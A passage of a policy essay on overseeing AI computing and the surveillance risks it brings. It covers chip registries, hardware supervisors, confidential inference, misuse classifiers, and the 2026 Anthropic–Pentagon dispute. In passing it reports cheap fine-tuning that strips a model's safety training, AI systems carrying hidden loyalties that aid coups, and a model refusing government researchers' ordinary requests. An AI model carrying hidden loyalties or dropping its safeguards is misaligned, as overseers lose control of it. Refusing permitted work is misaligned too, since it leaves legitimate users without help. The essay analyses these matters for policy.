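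An inspector could then compare the saved copies with the developer's record. The inspector cannot tell from the parameters alone how much computing went into the model, but can repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and check whether they lead from one saved copy to the next. The difficult part is preventing a developer from forging a record that passes. Shavit leaves this and several related technical problems for other researchers to solve, so the proposal is closer to a research plan than a finished system.

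This method would bring the inspector much closer to people's private information than the earlier ones. Companies sometimes train models on users' conversations, so a complete training record might contain the nurse's questions. Shavit wants the system to keep developers' models and data confidential, so the calculations would have to be repeated on machines that showed the inspector only whether the results matched. Consumer devices would be exempt. The system would do nothing about someone who used a finished model to plan an attack, because Shavit designed it to police training.

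### A second processor beside every chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general device, called a flexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a sealed, tamper-proof box containing an AI chip and a small supervising processor that observes every instruction and every transfer of data. The supervisor could prove to outsiders that the chip had kept to an agreed limit, such as a maximum number of operations, without showing them anything else it had observed. It could also stop the chip from exceeding the limit. The device was still only a concept in 2025.

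The supervisor would have access to everything, including the words of anyone who used a model on that chip. Outsiders would learn only what the supervisor's program released to them, so the users' privacy would depend on who could change the program. Requiring several governments to approve each change might reassure the governments, but it would help users only if the governments seldom shared interests that conflicted with the users' own.

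*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concludes that checks built into chips offer more insight into how people use the chips than any other method, but raise unsolved technical problems. For example, a country might not trust the chips' supplier, and owners might have to replace chips that turned out to be insecure.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) sees hardware of this kind as an alternative to restricting open-weight models. People in countries with few chips could download and adapt any model they liked, while the hardware checked that they followed the rules. This might please both the supporters of monitoring and those who want to spread computing power. But Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. A limit on large jobs would not catch one this small, so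 the supervisor would have to examine small jobs too. If the rule covered home computers, the nurse would have her own copy of the model, but her use of it would be monitored.

| Method | What somebody learns | Who learns it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Who owns which chips | Government | What the chips are doing |
| Customer identification | Who rents a lot of computing, and how much | Cloud company, and government above a threshold | Jobs divided among several companies |
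| Signal delay | How far away a chip can be | Chipmaker or whoever runs the landmarks | Chips in storage or transit |
| Training records | How a developer trained a model | Inspector | Misuse of a finished model |
| Supervising processor | Whatever its program releases | Whoever the program allows | Chips without a supervisor |

### Answering one question and no others

The last two methods would expose too much if an inspector read the data directly, so they need a way to answer one agreed question without revealing the rest. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of technology, suggested the name "structured transparency" for this. For example, a sniffer dog at an airport lets its handler find out whether a suitcase contains explosives without seeing what else is inside.

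In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask and colleagues (2020) argue that technical tools can now do something similar for many kinds of data. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether any customer of a cloud company has used more than 10²⁶ operations. Both sides inspect a small program and agree to run it on protected hardware. The program checks the company's usage records and returns a yes or no to the regulator. If the answer is no, the regulator learns nothing about any customer except that its total is within the limit.

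The company might give the program false records, so the method works better if the chips sign their own usage data. The answers can also reveal more than intended, because a regulator who could choose a new threshold each time could halve the range of possible answers with every question. Twenty questions about one customer could distinguish a million levels of usage. The two sides therefore have to agree on both the number of questions and their wording.

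Trask and colleagues say that these tools are not complete solutions. The technology can enforce an agreement about what to reveal, but it cannot ensure that the agreement is a good one. For example, the dog's handler could also train it to find cash without the travellers noticing.

### What AI companies see

None of the methods described so far would involve a regulator reading the nurse's conversation with a hosted chatbot, but the chatbot's provider can read it. The pressure to read it comes from the same fear of misuse that leads governments to count chips.

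AI companies use automated classifiers to screen conversations for misuse, and staff review some of those flagged. In August 2025 OpenAI said it sends conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others to a small team, which can ban the account and, if it sees an imminent threat of serious physical harm, refer the case to the police. At the time it did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. A policy Anthropic published in 2025 allowed it to keep conversations flagged as violations for up to two years. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required some organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using its more advanced models through its programming interface. This check does not affect most users, but it ends anonymity for people who need the most sensitive abilities, including researchers who look for software flaws.

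Other people can demand the records a company keeps. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, because the *New York Times* wanted evidence for its copyright lawsuit against the company. The order applied for several months and covered ordinary users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and could not have predicted that it would affect their deleted conversations. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying information removed.

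Screening can also fail to stop a dangerous user. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user whose conversations its systems had flagged for violence. Staff considered telling the police but decided that the case did not meet the company's standard for a referral. In February 2026 that person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said afterwards that it had changed its criteria. Referring more users to the police was the obvious response, but staff had to decide without knowing what would happen, and they had seen many other users who wrote about violence and never hurt anyone.

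### A million false alarms

The difficulty is that dangerous users are so rare. Suppose 100 of a company's billion users are planning a serious attack. An extremely good classifier might catch 99% of them and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the others. It would then flag 99 dangerous users and about a million innocent ones, so only about one flagged user in 10,000 would be dangerous. For even half of the flagged users to be dangerous, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in ten million.

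Human reviewers can narrow down the flagged conversations. Reading a million of them at ten minutes each would take about 170,000 hours, or a year's work for 85 people. A large company could afford this, but strangers would have read the private conversations of a million innocent people. If the reviewers cleared 99% of those people, they would still refer the other 10,000 to the police along with the dangerous users.

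The company's response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. If the company only declines to answer, the million innocent users lose one answer each, and most can ask again in different words. If it sends the police to their homes, the same error rate becomes intolerable. The nurse's question about copying hospital papers might set off a classifier for data theft. A refusal would annoy her, but she could lose her job if the company called her employer or the police.

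The calculation overstates the classifier's performance in one respect, since a careful attacker would spread a plan over many harmless-looking questions and the detection rate would fall below 99%. It also understates what a company could achieve by combining several warning signs. If an innocent user had a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off each of three alarms, and the alarms were independent, only one innocent user in a billion would set off all three. In practice the alarms would not be independent, since a virologist might set off all three every working day.

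Large data centres are few enough to oversee without this problem. If there are 500 of them and five are breaking a rule, a check with the same error rates would find nearly all five and wrongly flag about one honest site in every two runs. Even if 5% of the honest sites set off an alarm, inspectors could visit all 25 of them in a few months. This is the best argument that governments can oversee computing without watching its users, but it supports only the oversight of machines, because an AI company that screens a billion people for a hundred attackers has to watch all of them.

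### A conversation that the provider cannot read

An engineer might try to solve this by preventing the company from reading its users' conversations. Confidential computing processes data in a protected area of a chip that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Running a chatbot this way is called confidential inference. It could give the nurse much of the privacy of running a model on her desktop, while letting her use one far too large to run there.

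Before a user's phone sends a question to an AI model, the hardware in the data centre sends the phone a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The phone checks whether the fingerprint is on a public list of versions that outside researchers can inspect. If it is, the phone encrypts the question so that only a protected area of the hardware can decrypt it. The model answers inside that area, and the software then encrypts the reply and deletes the question. Apple introduced a similar system for its phones in 2024.

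She would still have to trust the chip's maker, whose signature authenticates the fingerprint. The company would still know that she had used the service, and when. The protection can also fail if an attacker has physical access to the server. In October 2025 university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack of this kind that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected areas on current Intel and AMD processors. The company has physical access because it owns the server, which is a serious weakness when the nurse wants protection from that company.

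Confidential inference also conflicts with screening for misuse. A company can put its classifier inside the protected area, where it can block a request for help with a pathogen. But if the classifier never reports the attempt, the nurse's neighbour can try a thousand different wordings, and the company can neither ban him nor learn from the one that worked. The classifier could release flagged conversations to human reviewers, but they would then again be reading the conversations of the million innocent people.

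A compromise would be to release only a count of blocked requests. The software could close an account when the count reached a limit, without telling anyone what the requests were. This would slow the neighbour down. It would also inconvenience the virologist, who could ask for an exemption by proving where she works. Governments would have to accept that the police would get no evidence this way, and many voters would not accept that after an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

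Even so, confidential inference would prevent the company from changing its rules in secret, as it can now. If the company widened its definition of misuse, the software's fingerprint would change, and researchers who followed the public list would notice. On the republican view of freedom, this is an improvement even for users who are never flagged, because known rules would limit the company's power over them. Users would still have no say in the rules.

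### Whether governments would choose the private design

Critics of narrow oversight often accept that engineers could build it, but they doubt that governments would choose it, because a privacy-preserving design costs more and gives officials less information. They also expect that once the hardware exists, someone will use it for other purposes.

One precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Two agencies would each hold half of a copy of every chip's key, and officials with legal permission to listen to a call could put the halves together. Despite this safeguard, the chip gave access to the content of every call, and users had to trust both agencies. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could forge the data officials needed to identify the right key while the encryption continued to work. The only obstacle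 was a 16-bit check value, which a computer could get past in about 65,000 guesses. The chip therefore alarmed law-abiding customers while doing little to stop a competent criminal. Few people bought it, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

A location check is far less intrusive than the Clipper chip was, but a buyer may find it hard to tell the two apart. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, after US politicians had called for chips that could report their location. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and its chief security officer cited the Clipper chip as a reason never to install them. In November 2026 the company made location checks compulsory for some customers. This is consistent with its earlier position, because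 software that measures a delay need not be able to switch a chip off. But a customer abroad has to trust that the software can't do so unless independent experts can inspect it, and each update would need another inspection.

Nvidia's own tool is a small example of how oversight grows. The company announced it in 2025 as an optional tool for managing a data centre. About a year later, some customers had to install it, and its purpose had become proving to the government that the chips were still there.

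The rules on rented computing have also expanded. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity as a service. The new rule does cover it. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 wording already prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Officials thus extended a control on objects to a service, partly by reinterpreting existing wording. A registry whose limits depended on similar wording could be expanded in the same way.

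Oversight tends to grow, but governments also drop controls. The November rule formally abolished the worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had designed for AI chips. President Biden's order on AI, which required developers to report large training runs, is also no longer in force.

Past practice suggests that governments choose whatever oversight method is cheap and available, which may be more or less private than the alternatives. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS is so short of money and modern technology that the most practical methods are those private companies can carry out. An agency that struggles to trace chips lacks the means to study what people do with them. But the same shortage makes it likely to rely on companies' existing customer records instead of paying for structured transparency. Supporters of the privacy-preserving design would have a better chance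 of getting it adopted if they made it the cheapest option.

### What Congress may require

By early December 2026 the United States had a rule on rented computing but no law requiring chips to verify their location. The Chip Security Act would require checks on the location of exported chips and make chipmakers report suspected smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026.

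Accounts differ on how much hardware the bill would require. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says that chipmakers would have to track their processors. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version the committee passed accepted existing security practices and did not force chipmakers to install tracking technology or a remote off-switch. That version would be less intrusive than critics predict. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says that the bill would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards, which could bring an off-switch back into consideration.

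The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the Chip Security Act. Allegations that a large Nvidia customer in Singapore had helped supply restricted chips to China had strengthened support for it in both parties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still exchanging revised wording at the end of the month, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them to Chinese users. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), published on 3 December, the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%.

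The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over rented computing. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that it has passed the House but not the Senate. BIS issued its November rule without waiting for the bill, although WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported it, apparently because it thought it needed the new authority. A court might also conclude that BIS needed that authority. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that data centres already renting out more computing than the rule allows have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

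A less prominent proposal may matter more for privacy. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in June, that would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. The rule on rented computing at least has a numerical threshold, whereas the effect of this bill would depend on how closely companies examine their customers for signs of misuse.

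### A trial with two teams of attackers

Governments and researchers could find out whether narrow oversight works by testing it in public. They would recruit perhaps 20 data centres owned by different companies and give a team of overseers only a registry, location checks, and the amount of computing each large customer used. A second team would try to break the rules by moving chips, dividing a training run among several sites, or submitting false records. The overseers would not know which sites were cheating, or how many.

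A second team of attackers would get everything the overseers had collected and try to work out who the data centres' users were and what they had been doing. Volunteers would have run jobs whose contents the organisers knew, so the organisers could check the team's guesses. The team should include an official with the power to demand more data, because safeguards that stop a hacker may not protect users from a government with that power.

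If the overseers found the large violations and the second team learned nothing about individuals, the supporters' promise would hold for large computers. If the overseers succeeded only after gaining access to customers' code and data, the critics would be right that narrow oversight either fails or becomes broader. The organisers should also change the rules halfway through, for example by asking the overseers to find a much smaller training run, and record how much more the overseers had to know about the customers to find it.

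AI companies could test confidential inference in a similar way. Volunteers would use a chatbot for ordinary purposes, while a few testers hidden among them tried to get dangerous help. The company would split the participants into two groups, each including testers. It would screen the first group's conversations with its usual methods and human reviewers, and the second group's only inside the protected area. If it stopped almost as many testers in the second group as in the first, it would have little reason to keep reading its users' conversations.

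## Whether companies, courts and legislatures can restrain surveillance

A chip that hides conversations from its owner protects only the people whose conversations it processes, and a government that wants to watch its citizens can use other machines. Stopping that government would require a company to refuse to supply the AI, a court or legislature to forbid the surveillance, or the officials involved to refuse to carry it out. The most public test so far of a company's refusal was a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense.

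### Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic made a version for them, Claude Gov, whose usage policy allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) bases its account of the dispute mostly on uncontested facts.

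In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its head, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. Meanwhile the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include the words "any lawful use".

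Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5:00 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

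Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California issued an injunction temporarily blocking most of the measures. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the other law. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtained AI during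 a war.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The department had first claimed that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivering it, but then backed away from this. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. But she stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

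On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. It held that the law in its case did not require a bad motive, and that the department could reasonably fear for soldiers' lives if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent.

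The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Both can be true, because a developer can train restrictions into a model before delivery and have no control over it afterwards. The majority also cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That evidence looks weak because, according to Lin's ruling, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

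While the courts deliberated, the department replaced Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the last stage of this work in September, and by early October the department had said that it no longer used Anthropic's products. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

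Both courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not settle whether the government may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* cites a *New York Times* report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contacted Michael the day after the ultimatum and had the outline of a deal within another 24 hours. By this account, OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had been trying to avoid. But OpenAI maintains that its contract protects the same two limits as Anthropic's and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit".

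The clauses published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) show why people could describe the deal so differently. They let the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and set limits that mostly refer to existing rules. For example, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or "Department policy" requires human control. The department could apparently loosen that limit by changing its own policy, but OpenAI says the department cannot, because the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. The published clauses give a date for the directive on autonomous weapons, but none explicitly prevents later changes to surveillance law from affecting the contract.

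The original terms prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, points out that this left the department free to use personal data it had bought from brokers. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal and some customers cancelled their accounts. On 2 March OpenAI announced an additional clause, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, expressly including deliberate tracking with purchased data. The ban on such tracking seems to be a real restriction, because US agencies generally consider it legal to buy the data.

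The new clause is still ambiguous. Tech Policy Press asks what "deliberate" and "intentional" mean for Americans whose records turn up in a large dataset that the government collected for another reason. The clause also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a court might read it as forbidding only what the law already forbids. OpenAI also reports an assurance that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service, but this is not in the clauses it published. Neither OpenAI's limit on surveillance nor Anthropic's covers foreigners living abroad.

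OpenAI may be better placed than Anthropic was to notice a violation. Its model runs only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own classifiers, and it has engineers with security clearances. Claude Gov gave users' requests a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. When an interviewer asked in June 2026 whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, Amodei said the company did not know. The remedy OpenAI mentions for a violation is to end the contract. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract and would probably never hear of the violation.

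Outsiders have trouble finding out what military AI contracts say. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages about contracts with four AI companies. The Intercept obtained the pages, many of them heavily redacted, by suing the government. One version of OpenAI's contract in these files includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. If the government's lawyer is unsure which limits on military AI it has signed, voters can hardly judge them.

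### When another supplier agrees

A supplier's refusal prevents surveillance only if every other capable supplier also refuses. The department had signed similar contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. If each had an 80% chance of refusing a particular use and decided independently, the chance of all four refusing would be only 41%. In practice the companies watch one another, so employee protests at one may encourage others to refuse, but a severe penalty for the first to refuse will discourage them. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

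The department had a new contract to replace Anthropic's within days, but it needed about seven months to remove Claude. In the meantime, it relied on a product it had labelled a security risk. A refusal can therefore delay a project and make it more expensive, and it can start a public argument. Most Americans would probably never have heard about the clause on mass surveillance if Anthropic had accepted the department's terms.

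Telephone and internet companies had tried refusing government demands for data before. After the attacks of September 2001, the telephone company Qwest declined to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order, but the agency got records from other companies. Yahoo fought a secret order to hand over users' communications in 2007 and 2008, but it lost in court, and the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. When Congress changed surveillance law in 2008, it also gave immunity from lawsuits to companies that had helped the NSA. A company that refuses may thus lose the government's business and lose in court, and Congress may later protect the competitors that complied.

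A government using an open-weight model does not need the developer's cooperation, because it can train away the model's refusals on its own computers. The developer may forbid this in its licence but will struggle to detect a violation on a classified network. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use, which Meta's licence prohibited. A few days later Meta announced that it would allow US defence and intelligence agencies to use Llama.

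Hardware is not an obstacle for most states, since a few hundred H100s could read a large country's messages. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, a government refused by every closed developer would wait about that long for an equivalent open model. For simple tasks such as sorting messages, an open model may already be good enough.

This creates an awkward choice for companies that want their limits to be enforceable. A supplier that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and switch the model off, as OpenAI says it can. But Hegseth objected to this dependence on the supplier, which gives governments a reason to prefer models they hold themselves. Supporters of spreading computing power want citizens to have AI that nobody else can withdraw, and a state can demand the same for the same reasons.

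### When nobody has to carry out the order

Buterin feared that AI would let rulers do without people who might disobey. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this could also help a small group seize power. They worry about AI systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that a developer builds into a model, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Their paper is about coups, but a leader planning one also needs to know who might resist, which surveillance could reveal.

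Officials can sometimes force changes to a surveillance programme by refusing to approve it. In March 2004 the US Justice Department concluded that part of President Bush's secret surveillance programme had no legal basis. The acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to approve the programme, and so did the attorney general, John Ashcroft, when White House officials visited him in hospital. Bush renewed it without their approval, but changed it after Comey prepared to resign, along with the head of the FBI and several others. The NSA stopped collecting records of Americans' internet communications in bulk, but resumed four months later, this time with an order from a secret court.

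AI would have left this check in place, because a president would still have lawyers. It threatens the check lower in the agency, where thousands of analysts, translators and technicians see what their agency is doing. Suppose each person who knows of an illegal programme has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 63% with 1,000 people and 5% with 50. The real probabilities are unknown, and people don't decide independently, but a smaller staff will generally find it easier to keep a secret.

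Developers could partly replace this check by training models to refuse illegal orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI systems in government follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that independent experts examine them for hidden loyalties. A contract that calls for "minimal refusal rates" could undermine such refusals, depending on which ones it covers.

The government has a serious objection to models that refuse orders. A soldier who disobeys can explain himself to a military court, which decides whether the order was lawful. A model may refuse because it has misunderstood the situation, and in combat nobody has time to correct it. The objection is weaker for surveillance, since a search of millions of people's records can usually wait an hour for a judge or a second official. A sensible rule might therefore let a model pause a search and refer it to someone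 outside the chain of command, but give it no such power over an operation already under way.

### What "all lawful uses" includes in the United States

Anthropic would have had little reason to insist on a separate clause if American law already prohibited mass surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records, covering 12,898 locations, from his phone company. Earlier Supreme Court cases had held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, largely does not protect information that people give to a company. The Court declined, by five votes to four, to apply that rule to phone location records, and held that police generally need a warrant to demand a week or more of them. The majority noted that such tracking was cheap compared with traditional methods, but it called its decision narrow and said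 it was not considering national security.

The police in *Carpenter* had demanded the records, but several agencies have taken the view that they need no warrant to buy similar ones from a data broker, as any company could. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchased data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have prohibited such purchases, but the bill died in the Senate. People whose phone apps sell their location may therefore have less protection when the government buys their records than when the police demand them.

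Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets the government target foreigners abroad without an individual warrant and make American companies hand over those foreigners' communications. If an American writes to one of them, the government collects her message too, and the FBI can later search the collection for her name. The contract between OpenAI and the department lists this Act among the laws the department must follow, so a use that complies with Section 702 is lawful under the contract.

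Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024. An amendment that would have required a warrant for most searches about Americans failed in the House in a 212 to 212 tie. Congress also required more companies to help with surveillance, including many that only have access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Press reports traced this change to a court decision that had excused a data centre operator from helping. Owners of large computers could therefore have new duties to assist surveillance, even if they never deal with the people whose messages pass through their machines.

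The 2024 renewal lasted for only two years, so the question returned to Congress in 2026. Such expiry dates are one of the few ways to make legislators review a secret programme regularly, and they give opponents bargaining power. Before the 2024 vote, the FBI had tightened its own rules, and its reported searches for Americans' information fell from about three million in 2021 to 57,094 in the year to November 2023, then to 5,518 the following year. These figures are the government's own and exclude searches of data that agencies have bought.

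Secrecy also makes it hard to challenge surveillance in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers argued that Section 702 was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had collected their communications, or certainly would, and the government would not tell them. Anthropic, by contrast, could sue because the president had announced its punishment on social media.

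### Exemptions for intelligence agencies in Europe

The European Union's AI Act restricts some surveillance far more clearly than American federal law does. It bans companies and public bodies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Police may not use live facial recognition in public except to search for certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use. Police have more freedom to use facial recognition on recorded footage, although the Act regulates this too.

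These rules do not apply to AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor operates it. The same facial recognition system could be illegal for a city's police to use but fall outside the Act when the country's intelligence service uses it. Other European law may still apply. In 2020, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy rules apply when governments make telephone and internet companies hand over data in bulk, even for national security purposes.

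The British government was the defendant in that case, but Britain has since left the EU. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that British intelligence agencies are using AI with few restrictions. It finds that they appear to use AI to analyse large amounts of public and private data, and that the tools can probably map people's relationships, predict their movements and pick out targets. When the government regulates AI, it still exempts intelligence agencies from many of the rules. In 2025 it gave its investment fund for national security technology another £330 million over four years.

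Privacy International campaigns against surveillance, and it had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and officials' public remarks. Its claims about the exemptions and the secrecy are therefore better supported than its claims about what the agencies do with their tools. Britain has some safeguards that the United States lacks, such as requiring both a minister and a senior judge to approve a warrant for bulk collection of communications. But a judge who approves the collection of data may not know what future AI models will be able to find in it.

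### Privacy laws for companies

A law that limits what companies collect also limits what a government can buy from them. Two American bills would have made companies collect only the data they needed for a permitted purpose, but neither became law. A House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. In June 2024, the same committee cancelled its meeting on a second bill, the American Privacy Rights Act.

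Legislators disagreed mainly about enforcement. Both bills would have let the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and, in some cases, individuals sue companies. Business groups opposed lawsuits by individuals, which they said would be expensive and often frivolous. Both bills would have replaced many state privacy laws, a particular concern in California because its own law was stronger in some respects. Both exempted government bodies and the contractors that handle data for them.

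Illinois's experience suggests that lawsuits by individuals can help restrain surveillance by companies. Since 2008, the state has required companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints or fingerprints, and has let individuals sue for $1,000 or more if a company breaks the rule. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. In 2022 the facial recognition company Clearview AI settled another by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide, but it could still sell to the police outside Illinois. The law thus did more to protect people from shops and employers than from the government. Illinois weakened the law in 2024 by reducing the damages that people can claim for repeated violations.

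A federal law with a right to sue might be more useful to the nurse than any promise by an AI company. If her hospital bought her browsing history, she could sue the hospital herself, without waiting for an agency that has lost many of its investigators. She would first have to find out about the purchase, so the law would also need to make brokers tell people which organizations had bought their data.

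### Why vendors should not decide

The government's argument against Anthropic deserves attention separately from its treatment of the company. Citizens can vote out a president but not Amodei or Altman, whom nobody elected. If a company can decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, it has power over national policy that voters never gave it and cannot take away. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the conservative America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to one that supplies the military with essential AI while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

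The companies partly agree. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies, and wanted democratic rules in place before those agencies got access.

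Pettit's idea of domination supports this argument up to a point. A supplier that restrains the government out of conscience is another kindly master, and its next chief executive may have different values. People who are glad that Anthropic refused might object to a company that refused to help enforce environmental law.

But the argument shows that elected representatives should set the limits, whereas the words "all lawful uses" came from a cabinet member's memorandum. Congress has never voted on whether the military may use AI to analyse purchased records of the whole population. Most of the relevant laws were passed before anyone could do this cheaply, so legislators did not choose to allow it either. Voters also can't hold officials responsible for programmes they don't know about. A government that wanted to rely on its democratic authority could ask Congress to authorise these uses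 openly.

Declining to sell a product also differs from commanding the military. Anthropic offered to help the department move to another supplier, so the department could still do whatever the law allowed. The government's case is strongest when a supplier has no competitors, because the supplier's refusal then works as a veto. In 2026 the department could turn to at least three other suppliers.

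### How the restraints compare

| Restraint | How quickly it acts | What can end it | Who gives it authority | What secrecy does to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's refusal | Days | Another supplier or an open-weight model | Company managers | The supplier may not see how customers use its model |
| Refusal by officials | Immediately | Replacing the officials, or their work | Their legal duties | They cannot easily appeal to the public |
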